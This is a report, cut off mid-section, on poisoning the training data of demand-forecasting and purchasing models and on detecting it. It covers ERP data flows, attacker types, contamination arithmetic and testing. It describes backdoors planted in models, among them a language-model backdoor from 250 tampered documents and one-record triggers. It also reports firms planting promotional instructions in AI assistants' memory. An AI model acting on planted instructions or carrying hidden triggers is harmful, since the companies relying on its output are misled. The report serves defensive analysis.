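# Data poisoning of demand-forecasting and purchasing models: how it works and how to detect it

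## From sales records to purchase orders, and how the records can be poisoned

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy in a coming period. Shops, wholesalers and manufacturers use the estimates to decide what to order from their suppliers. Some now produce the estimates with machine learning. They fit a model to their own past sales and use its forecasts to calculate order quantities. Companies usually keep these sales records in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, along with their stock, purchasing and payment records.

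Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or deleting training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. When a model determines what a company buys, someone who can alter the sales history can change the orders without editing the orders themselves. Most research on poisoning is about other systems, such as image classifiers and language models, so claims about ordering are largely inferred from how ordering systems work.

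### One item, from the till to the purchase order

An item is one product at one location, such as a bag of ground coffee at one supermarket branch. Ordering software makes a forecast and an order for each item.

When a cashier scans an item, the till writes a row with the product code, branch, time, quantity and price. A transfer job, often overnight, copies the row into the ERP system, which lowers the branch's recorded stock by one. Returns, deliveries, write-offs of damaged goods, and corrections that staff enter after counting the shelf reach the same tables by other routes. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for automating supermarket supply chains, lists shrinkage, misplaced goods and data-entry errors among the reasons why recorded and physical stock disagree. Manual changes to stock figures are therefore routine, and finding one is only weak evidence of poisoning.

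Before a model can train on these rows, somebody has to join them with records of prices, promotions and holidays in one training table. Matching records from different sources is difficult. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes Firebird, a system that helps Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect. Its developers had to combine 12 datasets in which the same address could appear under different spellings. The coffee records pose similar problems, such as a new product code after a change of pack size, or a promotions calendar that the marketing team keeps in a spreadsheet. Someone who can edit the joining code or the promotions calendar could therefore change what the model trains on while every row in the ERP system stays correct.

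*Process Chain for Artificial Intelligence-Based Demand Forecasting and Procurement Scheduling*, a 2025 position paper by Hohn and Sieberg on small and medium-sized manufacturers, lists what goes into such a table. The inputs include the identities of the customer and the article, past demand, order frequency, average order quantity, the time of year, public economic indices, and some customers' advance announcements of what they expect to buy. Hohn and Sieberg propose a single model for all customers and articles, because one customer alone often supplies too few data points. The inputs for each customer also include what all the other customers bought of the same article. This seems to mean that false records attached to one customer could shift the forecasts for the rest, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

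The trained model then takes in the coffee's recent sales and the calendar and returns a forecast. Suppose it forecasts sales of 240 bags before the next delivery, and the company wants 40 in reserve and has 100 in stock. The branch needs 180 bags, or fifteen cases of twelve. Real order rules are more complicated, but even this calculation has three inputs that false records can distort: the forecast, which comes from the sales history; the reserve, which usually depends on how far off past forecasts were; and the recorded stock.

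Often a field in the item's record names the supplier, so the software doesn't have to choose one. Other systems compare several suppliers. The purchasing component that Bandara and colleagues designed, for example, weighs each supplier's quality history, delivery reliability and price, all of which also come from records that someone keeps.

The result is a planned order, which is still only a suggestion. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, part of the documentation for its Dynamics 365 ERP software, describes three ways of "firming" a planned order, that is, turning it into a real purchase order:

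- A planner selects planned orders from a list and confirms them.
- The system firms every planned order whose date falls within a set number of days. For purchase orders this works only if the item has a supplier assigned to it.
- A scheduled job firms every planned order that matches a saved query.

Microsoft warns that careless use of the query method can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders" and tells users to preview the selection first. The software can also group the planned orders for one supplier into the lines of a single purchase order, so an inflated line for coffee may reach an approver among hundreds of normal ones.

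### How much of this runs without a person

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that people still make the purchasing decisions in most companies. Bandara and colleagues describe decision-making in most large retail organizations as predominantly manual. Category managers extract till data weekly or monthly and estimate demand in spreadsheets or simple dashboards, purchasing staff work out the quantities, and category managers approve the orders. Bandara and colleagues are proposing a tool to automate this process, which gives them some incentive to overstate how manual it is. Hohn and Sieberg found that staff in smaller manufacturers also set order quantities and dates mostly by hand and from experience. *AI in Forecasting* (Junghans, Neumann and Teich, 2025) compared the major ERP systems and found that adoption of AI forecasting inside them remains limited.

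The Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern among larger firms when it surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in the last quarter of 2025. According to *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), over 70% of the companies had invested in an advanced planning system, and forecasting was the use of AI they had most commonly scaled up. But many planners had gone back to spreadsheets, and only 7% of respondents reported value from generative AI or AI agents (software that carries out several steps of a task by itself). Garro, Caffrey and colleagues write that fully autonomous planning "remains an aspiration".

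RELEX, a company that sells planning software, ran a larger survey of 514 supply chain leaders in January 2026, according to the trade publication The Shelby Report (2026). Of these, 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide, and 10% would trust AI to make fully independent decisions. RELEX's *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), an article from June, describes the 10% as people who already trust AI with critical decisions that no human reviews. However, the March press release from RELEX (2026) uses "would trust", which refers to willingness, so the 10% is not an estimate of how many companies let AI order alone.

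PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) reported in October that the retailer Apparel Group runs forecasting and replenishment "autonomously" across 85 brands and 2,500 stores, though a planner may still review large or odd orders. In TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026), the chief executive of the American chain BJ's Wholesale Club said it uses AI for store replenishment because a store selling $40 million a year and one selling $200 million need such different inventory plans that even a very good planner struggles to model both. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that retailers are beginning to let AI decide what to order and negotiate with suppliers. It also quotes a technology chief at Guitar Center, which still deals with its vendors through traditional purchase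 orders and shipping notices.

These figures probably understate how many orders go out unattended. RELEX and the Boston Consulting Group asked about AI, and automatic firming is a rule based on a set number of days, not AI. A company could truthfully answer that it lets no AI decide alone while such a rule turns its forecast-driven planned orders into purchase orders every night. Neither survey reports the share of purchase orders sent without anyone reading them, which would be the useful number.

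Approval by a person is also a weak check on its own. Bandara and colleagues describe how a large supermarket chain has hundreds of active suppliers and a high volume of purchase orders every day or week. An approver would likely stop an order for 1,500 cases of coffee, but would be less likely to question an order for 20 cases instead of 15.

### Three kinds of poisoning, and input manipulation

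ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* divides attacks by intent: some derail a model's overall performance, and others make it produce outputs that the attacker chose. Two further terms are necessary for ordering systems, one for behaviour that stays hidden until something sets it off, and one for attacks that leave the model itself alone. With the coffee as the example, the four look like this:

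- Untargeted poisoning makes a model worse overall. An attacker has changed quantities across thousands of sales rows, and after the next retraining the forecasts for most items miss by more than they used to. The chain runs short of some goods and throws others away.
- Targeted poisoning changes the output for chosen items or dates while overall accuracy stays normal. False sales of the coffee raise its forecast from 240 bags to 300, so the branch orders twenty cases and not fifteen. Averaged over 20,000 items, the forecast error barely moves.
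- A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a certain pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. The model forecasts coffee sensibly for months. Then a particular sequence of daily sales turns up in its recent data, the forecast jumps, and the system plans an order several times the usual size.
- Input manipulation changes the recent data fed to an already trained model, without changing how it was trained. Someone has overstated last week's coffee sales, so this week's forecast is too high. It returns to normal once someone corrects the week.

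A company that watches only its average forecast error would probably notice the untargeted attack and miss the targeted one. A backdoor would also go undetected in any test on data that didn't contain the trigger.

Bandara and colleagues built a system whose language models are fine-tuned (given further training for a narrow task) on sales records, supplier interaction logs, purchase order histories and inventory records. False rows in this data could affect the component that picks suppliers as well as the one that forecasts. ITPro cites a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. That study concerned general text, so applying the number to purchasing records would be a guess.

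### Why forecasting blurs the line

Poisoning is easy to distinguish from input manipulation in an image classifier, because the photographs used to train it are separate from those it later classifies. A forecasting model has no such separation, since it is trained on the same sales history that it later uses as input.

Suppose the coffee model uses the last eight weeks of sales for each forecast, and the company retrains it on the first of each month using two years of history. Someone enters 60 false sales in the first week of March. For the rest of March, those rows distort the forecast only as recent input, so this is input manipulation. On 1 April the model trains on them, so this becomes poisoning too. By early May the rows are more than eight weeks old and no longer part of the recent input, but they remain in the training table for nearly two more years.

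The repair also depends on the date. In March, correcting the rows and rerunning the forecast is enough. From April, someone must also retrain the model, because correcting the rows doesn't change a model already trained on the false ones.

The distinction between poisoning and input manipulation is clearer for some methods than for others. A moving average, which forecasts next week's sales as the mean of recent weeks, has no separate training step, so the distinction more or less disappears. If a company buys a model trained on other data and never retrains it, the company's own false records can only act as input manipulation, although whoever supplied the original training data could have poisoned it.

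Researchers who study electricity grids have met the same difficulty. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of attacks on power systems, notes some overlap between poisoning and "false data injection", the field's older term for feeding false measurements to the software that runs a grid. The review separates the two partly by vocabulary, since "poisoning" is more specific to machine learning. For an ordering system, it is more practical to ask whether any model has trained since the false record went in.

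### Who can reach which records

A company's definition of demand determines who can falsify its demand data. If the training table counts orders received, a business customer can add to it by placing an order. If it counts deliveries, as Hohn and Sieberg suggest for past demand, an order that the customer cancels before shipment doesn't appear in it. If it counts sales at the till, anyone can add to it by buying something.

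Insiders can poison the records using the access their jobs give them. A store manager can adjust stock counts, a buyer can edit lead times or supplier ratings, and a data engineer may be able to rewrite the training table. Insiders also know which corrections pass as routine. Some act on a grudge or take a kickback from a supplier whose goods the system then orders in larger quantities, but the most common motive is probably to make their own performance figures look better.

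Trading partners can corrupt the records without access to the system, because the company takes in data they supply. A business customer can place orders it doesn't intend to keep, or announce more demand than it expects. It may want to secure scarce goods, or to have the seller carry stock in case it needs some. In Hohn and Sieberg's design, the announcements and their later revisions go straight into the model. The design also computes a reliability score for each customer by comparing past announcements with actual demand, which is a partial defence, though probably not meant as one. A customer that exaggerates every month would get a poor score, but one that exaggerates once after two years of accurate announcements would not get a poor score in time, if at all. Suppliers can influence other records, such as promised delivery dates and prices, which affect who gets the next order.

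A shopper or a competitor can poison only the records that purchases and returns create. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for how the public can put pressure on technology companies, counts random clicking and fake profile details as data poisoning, and distinguishes people acting alone from organized groups. It describes almost any data-driven technology as vulnerable. Against a supermarket, the attack is slow and costs money, because each false signal requires a real purchase and a trip to return the goods. But the records come from real transactions, so checking their origin would reveal nothing wrong. Much depends on how the training table handles returns. Most of the false demand disappears if the table subtracts returns from the original week's sales, but it stays if the table keeps gross sales and logs returns separately.

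The attacker with the widest reach is an intruder in the ERP system, who might change sales, stock and supplier records together so that they agree with one another. For quick theft, such an intruder seems to have little need to tamper with a forecasting model, since they could create a false purchase order directly or change the bank account on a supplier's record. Poisoning the model is more useful for sabotage, or for a supplier who wants steady extra business, because an auditor can find a false purchase order, whereas an inflated forecast produces orders that the company's own system generated in the normal way. The effect can also outlast the intruder, since false rows influence each retrained model until someone removes them. Other data needs protection too, such as the field that assigns a supplier to an item, which determines who receives an automatically firmed order without involving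 any model.

### Documented cases and near-analogues

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a model that places orders. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that discovered such an attack would have little reason to disclose it, and a successful targeted attack would look like a run of poor forecasts.

Articles on the subject tend to describe attacks that could happen. *Secure by Design*, published by Logistics Viewpoints in March 2026, describes distorted demand data affecting replenishment and a manipulated feed of supplier performance shifting orders between suppliers. An ITPro article describes poisoned inputs halting production lines. Neither article names an affected company. The mechanisms are plausible, but these articles provide no evidence of how often such attacks happen.

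Bad data has disrupted real orders. The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in 2013 and announced in January 2015 that it would close all 133 of them. Joe Castaldo's account in *Canadian Business* (2016) describes item records full of errors that staff made while rushing to prepare for the opening: dimensions in inches where the system expected centimetres, wrong currencies, and missing fields. Shelves stood empty while warehouses overflowed. Nobody intended this, and the failure had other causes besides data. But Castaldo also describes something close to an insider attack. Managers judged analysts by the share of their products in stock, and some analysts switched off automatic replenishment for certain products because the system then stopped reporting those products as out of stock. This left stores without the goods, although the analysts were changing a setting,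 not training records, and their aim was to protect their own numbers.

The Boston Consulting Group report by Garro and colleagues describes a smaller accident at a medical technology company. Its planning system overstated how much to produce even when its demand figures were accurate, because the system's lead times, capacity limits and stock calculations did not match reality. Correcting these, along with better forecast validation and a stronger planning process, lowered the demand signal by about $100 million within months. Records other than sales records can evidently change orders substantially, so a defender who protects only the sales history would leave them open to poisoning.

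Cisco's losses in 2001 are the usual example of inflated orders between firms. Network equipment was scarce during the preceding boom, and customers placed duplicate orders with several sellers, intending to keep whatever arrived first. Cisco treated the orders as demand and committed to buying components to meet it. When the boom ended, the duplicates disappeared, and Cisco wrote off roughly $2.2 billion of inventory. The customers knew they were overstating their needs, which makes this closer to deliberate falsification than anything at Target. It wasn't data poisoning in the strict sense, because they were trying to get equipment and distorted Cisco's forecasts only as a side effect. But a trading partner who set out to poison a forecast would produce the same kind of record.

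Firms have also begun to manipulate other companies' AI systems for commercial reasons. ITPro reports that Microsoft researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts, by 31 companies, to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. These attempts did not target training data, and the assistants were not placing orders. But the companies were legitimate businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them, and a supplier has much the same incentive when a customer lets software choose between vendors.

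## Calculating how far false records move an order

How far a false record moves an order depends on the rule that turns past sales into an order quantity, so two companies with the same history and the same false records can place very different orders. The simplest rule to analyse comes from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose a quantity before knowing demand and loses money on both unsold units and sales missed for lack of stock.

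### The order as a quantile of demand

Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost of ordering *a* units when demand turns out to be *D* as:

overage cost × max(*a* − *D*, 0) + underage cost × max(*D* − *a*, 0)

The overage cost is the loss on each unsold unit, and the underage cost is the loss on each missed sale. Let F(*a*) be the probability that demand is *a* or less. With that probability, one more unit would stay on the shelf and incur the overage cost. Otherwise it would sell and save the underage cost. Ordering more pays until these two effects balance:

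F(*a*) = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost) = r

This r is the critical ratio, the probability of meeting demand at which one more unit is expected to cost as much as it earns. The order with the lowest expected cost is the r-quantile of demand, meaning demand stays at or below that quantity with probability r. If missing the sale of a bag of coffee costs $1.90 and an unsold bag costs 10 cents, r is 0.95.

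A company doesn't know the true distribution of demand, but it can sort its past weeks from lowest to highest sales and order the amount sold in the week 95% of the way up the list. False records change the amount it orders by changing which week is at that position.

Suppose a fraction e of the records is false and extremely high. None of the false records lie below an ordinary quantity x, so the share of records at or below x is (1 − e)F(x), where F is the clean distribution. The company orders the quantity at which this share equals r, which is the higher quantile r/(1 − e) of the clean distribution. If the false records are extremely low, they all lie below x, so the share is e + (1 − e)F(x) and the order moves to the clean quantile (r − e)/(1 − e).

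These formulas follow Huber's contamination model, a standard model in robust statistics that mixes a fraction e of arbitrary data into the true data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) contrasts it with a stronger adversary, who looks at the sample before choosing which true records to replace. In a sales table, an intruder who overwrites weeks at random fits Huber's model, but one who overwrites the busiest weeks with low figures removes evidence of high demand as well as adding false evidence of low demand. This moves the order down to the clean quantile r − e. Overwriting the quietest weeks with high figures moves it up to r + e.

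The table applies these formulas to an invented depot. Its weekly demand for coffee follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 bags and a standard deviation of 200. With r = 0.95, the clean order is about 1,329 bags.

| Records overwritten | Order with 2% false | Order with 4% false |
|---|---|---|
| Random weeks, with extremely high figures | 1,374 | 1,462 |
| Random weeks, with extremely low figures | 1,327 | 1,325 |
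| Quietest weeks, with extremely high figures | 1,376 | 1,465 |
| Busiest weeks, with extremely low figures | 1,295 | 1,268 |

At the costs given above, the rise to 1,462 increases the expected weekly cost of unsold bags and missed sales from about $41 to about $48. This increase is small for one item, but a supplier who benefits from the larger order may care more about the volume than the buyer's costs.

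### Why high records do more damage than low ones

With r at 0.95, only 5% of the clean records lie above the order. Once the share of false high records, e, reaches 1 − r, or 5% here, the formula gives no upper limit, and the order can be whatever figure the attacker entered. False low records would have to make up 95% of the table to have the same effect in the other direction. *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the general result that the share of contamination that can make a quantile useless is r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller.

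At r = 0.5, 4% false records can move the depot's order by only about 10 bags in either direction. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) proves the formula for this case, the median, and shows that no false values can move it further than the formula allows. For goods such as fresh sandwiches, where an unsold unit may cost more than a missed sale, r can fall well below 0.5, and false low records become the greater danger.

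Plausible false figures can move the order as far as extreme ones. A quantile depends on how many records lie above it, not on how far above, so replacing a random 4% of weeks with 1,500 bags moves the order to 1,462, and replacing them with a million bags has the same effect. Genuine demand at the depot exceeds 1,500 bags about once in three years, so a filter that rejects impossible values would miss this attack.

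A percentage of false records that sounds large can also be only a few records. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) point out in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* that a year of weekly demand gives only tens of samples, and that older data may no longer be relevant. With 52 true weeks and r = 0.95, adding two false high weeks makes the order equal the busiest true week of the year. Adding a third false week makes the order equal one of the false figures.

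Small samples also make such changes hard to notice. Besbes and Mouchtaki calculated how much more, on average, ordering at the sample quantile can cost than the ideal order when the data are honest. At a critical ratio of 0.9, the extra cost in the worst case is 26.8% with 20 samples and 8.1% with 100. For the invented depot, an order calculated from 104 honest weeks has a standard error of roughly 40 bags. The 2% attack moves the order by 45 bags, so someone checking only that order could hardly tell the attack from chance error. The same shift across hundreds of items from one supplier would be much easier to detect, because chance errors would mostly cancel out.

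*Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) analyses orders based on large samples in which a fraction e of the data can be arbitrarily wrong. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to e multiplied by the maximum possible demand. No ordering policy achieves a better rate, including distributionally robust policies, which plan for a range of possible demand distributions, but other policies may lose less by a constant factor. The result also suggests a simple precaution that the paper doesn't propose. A tight limit on the weekly sales figure that the system will accept reduces the maximum, and so reduces the worst-case loss that a given share of false records can cause.

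The formulas above assume that the company sorts its sales figures and picks one. Many models instead predict a quantile from inputs such as price, promotions and the time of year, which can be far more fragile. According to *A universal robustification procedure* (2022), the sample quantile tolerates a modest number of contaminated records, but quantile regression, the classical method for predicting a quantile from inputs, has a breakdown point of 1/n when an attacker can falsify the inputs too. This means that one bad record among n can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. The formulas therefore guarantee nothing for this kind of model, and someone has to test it directly.

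### When the rule uses an average and a spread

Another common approach sets the stock target at the average forecast plus a multiple of the standard deviation of past errors. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on why orders fluctuate more than sales, uses a target of this form. For normally distributed demand, the average plus 1.645 standard deviations equals the 95% quantile, so on clean data the depot would order 1,329 bags under either rule.

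Adding one false week of 3,000 bags to 104 true weeks raises the average to 1,019 and the standard deviation from 200 to about 278, so the order becomes about 1,477. With the same false week, the quantile rule would give about 1,348. If an extra zero makes the false figure 30,000, the average-based order rises to roughly 5,900, while the quantile order stays at 1,348.

Falsely recording zero sales in that extra week lowers the average to 990 but raises the standard deviation to about 222. The higher standard deviation adds more to the order than the lower average takes away, so the order rises to about 1,355. Someone investigating an inflated order should therefore look for falsely low sales as well as inflated ones.

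The average-based rule is very sensitive to a single extreme figure, while the quantile rule is sensitive to a handful of plausible ones, which are harder to find. A defender needs to know which rule the ordering software applies before deciding what to look for.

### One false sale, followed through later orders

The newsvendor problem treats each order separately, but in most shops unsold goods stay on the shelf and affect the next order. Under an order-up-to policy, the company orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods already on the way, up to a target. Suppose the target is two weeks of forecast demand, because deliveries take two weeks, and the forecast is the average of the last eight weeks' demand. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2019) describes such moving averages as popular in industry.

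Someone records a sale of 100 units that never happened:

1. The system lowers recorded stock by 100, although the goods are still on the shelf, and orders 100 to replace them.
2. The eight-week average rises by 100/8, or 12.5 units a week. The target covers two weeks, so it rises by 25, and the system orders those as well. The extra order is 125 units.
3. Eight weeks later the false sale drops out of the average. The target falls by 25, and that week's order is 25 units smaller.

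The company has then bought 100 units more than it needed. Those units are on the shelf but missing from the stock record, so the system orders again without waiting for them to sell. This lasts until someone counts the stock and corrects the record.

The general equation in the chapter by Chen and colleagues gives the same numbers. With a lead time of L weeks and an average over p weeks, each unit of last week's demand adds 1 + L/p to the order, and each unit of demand from the week that has just dropped out of the average subtracts L/p. Here L/p is 2/8. The calculation leaves out any reserve based on past forecast errors. Including one would probably make the first jump larger.

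The outcome also depends on which table the attacker reached. If the false sale exists only in the copy of the history used for forecasting, recorded stock stays correct. The system orders 25 units too many and, eight weeks later, 25 too few, so the surplus is temporary. An attacker can move the order further, without adding any false sales, by changing the recorded lead time. For an item that sells 1,000 units a week, changing it from two weeks to three raises the target by 1,000 units.

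This policy amplifies honest demand too. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that families used nappies at a fairly constant rate while retailers' orders for them varied widely, and they named this growth in variability the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, studied how forecasting and lead times contribute to it. For a moving average and demand that is independent from week to week, their chapter gives a lower limit:

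variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squares of the two weights in the order equation, (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)². With L = 2 and p = 8, it is 1.625. Averaging over four weeks instead of eight makes it 2.5.

This helps to conceal false sales. If the item's weekly demand has a standard deviation of 200 units, the standard deviation of its orders is at least 255, so an extra 125 units in one week would not stand out. The effect can also carry false demand further up the supply chain. A manufacturer that sees only the retailer's orders has to forecast from them, so one false sale in a shop's records could affect production plans at a company whose systems the attacker never accessed.

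### Low forecasts that confirm themselves

The table for the invented depot leaves out what happens after the order, so an attacker may gain more by entering low figures at random than the small amount it suggests. A shop can't sell what it doesn't have, so recorded sales equal demand or the available stock, whichever is smaller. Statisticians call such demand data censored. When a false increase leaves the shop with too much stock, its true sales show that the forecast was too high, but when a false decrease makes it sell out, its records show sales no higher than the low forecast.

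Airlines' demand forecasts have spiraled downward without any attacker. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes an airline that uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for high-fare passengers. If cheap tickets are available, some of those passengers buy them instead, so high-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand, reserves fewer seats and releases more cheap ones, and high-fare sales fall again.

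The depot can get stuck at a low order in a similar way. Suppose that overwriting the busiest weeks has reduced its order to 1,268, and that unsold coffee doesn't carry over to the next week. Demand exceeds 1,268 in about 9% of weeks, and in each of them the till records exactly 1,268 sales. Once the history consists entirely of weeks with that order, the 95% quantile of recorded sales is 1,268, so the company keeps ordering that quantity even after every false record has gone. A rule based on the average plus 1.645 standard deviations is less resistant to a single wild record than the quantile rule, but here it would bring the order most of the way back, to about 1,305.

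Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* that if every past order was below the ideal quantity, no method can reliably learn that quantity, even from unlimited sales records. This is because different patterns of demand above the largest order would produce the same sales.

Occasionally ordering more than the forecast suggests helps because it reveals demand that stockouts hide. Kumar and Mouchtaki tested this numerically with the Kaplan-Meier method, which treats a sold-out week as evidence that demand was at least the amount sold. In a history of 50 observations, replacing one censored observation with one from a deliberately overstocked period reduced the worst-case loss by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. A company that suspects poisoning could do the same to check whether a forecast is low because customers want less or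 because its shelves were empty. Those few observations would strongly affect the forecast, so they would need better protection than ordinary sales records.

The Kaplan-Meier method also requires data on which weeks sold out. If the company infers this from recorded stock, an error in the stock record can make an empty shelf look like a lack of demand.

### Small errors in the stock record

*Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) simulates what happens when stock disappears without anyone recording it. The paper is about theft and similar losses, not poisoning, but an overstated stock record affects ordering in the same way whatever its cause.

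Kang and Gershwin simulated a shop that sold a single item, with average demand of 10 units a day and a standard deviation of 2. The shop ordered 50 units whenever recorded stock plus goods on the way fell to 41 or less, and deliveries took three days. Nobody counted the stock for 365 days. With no stock losses, this policy left 0.5% of demand unmet. Kang and Gershwin then made units vanish at random and averaged 500 runs for each rate of loss. When losses equalled 1% of average demand, 17% of demand went unmet. At 2.4%, more than half went unmet. The lost sales could be ten or twenty times the number of units that vanished.

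The losses do so much damage because the error they cause in the stock record accumulates. At a 1% loss rate, about one unit disappears every ten days, and by the end of the year recorded stock exceeds real stock by up to 36 units. If the gap passes 41, the shelf can be empty while the record still shows too much stock to trigger an order. With no sales to lower the record, the system never orders again. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. At 2.4%, the gap would reach 41 after roughly 170 days, which is consistent with more than half the year's demand going unmet.

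By the same arithmetic, one false entry that overstated this shop's stock by 42 units, about four days of sales, would stop its orders once the real goods ran out. The shop would then record zero sales every day. A model later trained on those records would treat the zeros as a collapse in demand, so a false stock record can poison a demand forecast even if nobody alters the sales data.

Shorter lead times made the simulated shop more fragile. With instant delivery it needed a smaller reserve, and a 1% loss left three quarters of demand unmet. The freeze came after 95 days on average, compared with 349 days for two-day delivery. Larger order quantities reduced the harm because the shop held more stock. These figures come from simulating one item for a year without a stock count, so they show how the mechanism can cause harm but don't predict how much a typical supermarket would suffer.

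Still, a 1% loss is realistic. Kang and Gershwin cite a European survey in which retailers' unexplained losses came to about 1% of sales. At a global retailer they studied, only 51% of stock records matched the shelf exactly, and about a quarter were wrong by six units or more.

One remedy they describe is a simple check on sales. In their simulation, the chance of a day without any demand is less than one in a million, so a manager who sees zero sales can safely assume that the shelf is empty and reset the record to zero, which lets ordering resume. The check works only for items that normally sell every day, because a slow seller may really go a week without a sale. Somebody has to count the stock of slow sellers, and Chehrazi (2025), in *Exact Characterization of the Jointly Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy*, works out when a shop should do so if it can observe neither its losses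 nor its unmet demand.

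## Testing a forecasting model with poisoned data

When a model forecasts from dozens of inputs, no simple formula gives the effect of a false record. A tester has to poison a copy of the training data, train a model on it and compare the results with those of a model trained on the clean data. Most published tests on forecasting models use electricity, traffic or weather data rather than sales records.

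### Setting up a test

The tester makes two copies of the same history, alters one, and trains the same kind of model on each. Both models then forecast a later, unaltered period that neither was trained on. Neural networks trained twice on identical data can give slightly different forecasts, so the tester needs to train each model several times to see how much the forecasts differ by chance.

The outcome of a poisoning test depends on what the tester assumes about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on regression models in these terms. The goal can be untargeted or targeted poisoning.

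In their "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the fitted model. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker has neither the training data nor the fitted model, but knows the inputs and the algorithm and can collect similar data to practise on. A company's own data engineer has close to white-box knowledge. A supplier probably knows less than the black-box attacker, so a black-box test may still overstate what a supplier could do.

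Tests usually limit the attacker to a set number of false records, with values inside the range of the genuine ones. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier studies rarely let the attacker control more than 20% of the training set. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they are calculated differently. Ten false records added to 100 genuine ones can be reported as 10% of the number of genuine records or as 9.1% of the resulting table. Other studies overwrite genuine records instead of adding false ones, so the size of the table doesn't change.

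Three measurements are useful for an ordering system:

- Overall error is how far the forecasts miss on normal data, often given as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses.
- Error on the target is how far the forecast is from the figure the attacker wanted. A low number means the attack worked.
- The cost of the resulting decision takes one more step. The tester calculates an order from the poisoned forecast, compares it with the demand that really occurred, and adds up the cost of unsold units and missed sales.

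In a backdoor test, the tester should also feed the trigger to the clean model, because the trigger is a change to recent data and can shift any model's forecast. The shift in the clean model's forecast is the effect of input manipulation, and only the additional shift in the poisoned model's forecast comes from the poisoned training.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input, such as last week's sales or the price, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Jagielski and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning on linear models fitted by ordinary least squares and by three variants that penalise large weights (ridge, LASSO and elastic net). Their data came from health care, loan assessment and real estate. Unlike in earlier attacks on classifiers, the attacker could choose the recorded outcome of each false record as well as its inputs. In a sales table, that would mean choosing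 the quantity sold as well as the price or date.

The attacks raised the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. Because this measure squares each error, the typical forecast error in that worst case grew about twelvefold. In a case study on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, the strongest attack changed the doses of 75% of patients by 93% on average, and those of a tenth of these patients by 359%. A company whose forecasts got this much worse would notice soon after retraining. The paper also proposes TRIM, a defence that repeatedly refits the model without the records that fit it worst.

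Researchers have also studied targeted poisoning of linear models that forecast demand in supply chains. The attacker controls the forecast for one chosen sample, much as in the first section's example of false coffee sales.

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, used records from a public forecasting competition held in 2012 to show that an attacker can corrupt forecasts of electricity demand even when an outlier detector screens the data. They designed the attack on a linear model, where a formula estimates the new weights without retraining, and then used that solution against other models, including a neural network. Replacing a linear model with a neural one is therefore probably no defence in itself. Electricity demand is much smoother than the sales of one item in one shop, so an outlier detector would probably do even worse on sales records.

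#### A backdoor from one record

One bad record can make a quantile regression arbitrarily wrong, as the previous section explained. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one false record can plant a backdoor and have little effect on normal predictions, which may be worse for a defender. The attacker doesn't need to see any individual training record, only to know the size of the training set, the range of the inputs and outputs, the type of model and how the company trains it. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model.

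Suppose the training table has a column for a type of promotion the company has never used, so every row contains zero. Adding one false row with a large value in that column and very high sales causes the model to give the column a weight. This has no effect while the column contains zero, but the forecast jumps when someone later enters a value there. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a poisoned linear model can give exactly the same predictions as a clean one on normal data if that data has zero mean and zero variance in the direction of the false record. Accuracy tests would miss such a backdoor, so looking for columns that hardly ever vary, and for the few rows where they do, would be more useful.

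Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether such a record would survive ordinary data checks. For linear classifiers, their worst-case bound on how extreme the record must be grows with the number of clean records, unless the chosen direction is unused in the clean data. Much less extreme records were enough in their experiments, which covered tasks such as detecting spam and phishing and recognising images, but not forecasting.

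#### False inputs to a fixed model

Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) is about what this report calls input manipulation. The model is fixed, and the attacker knows it and has limited influence over the recent values fed into it. An autoregressive model forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones. It then uses that forecast as an input when forecasting the value after it, so an error carries forward.

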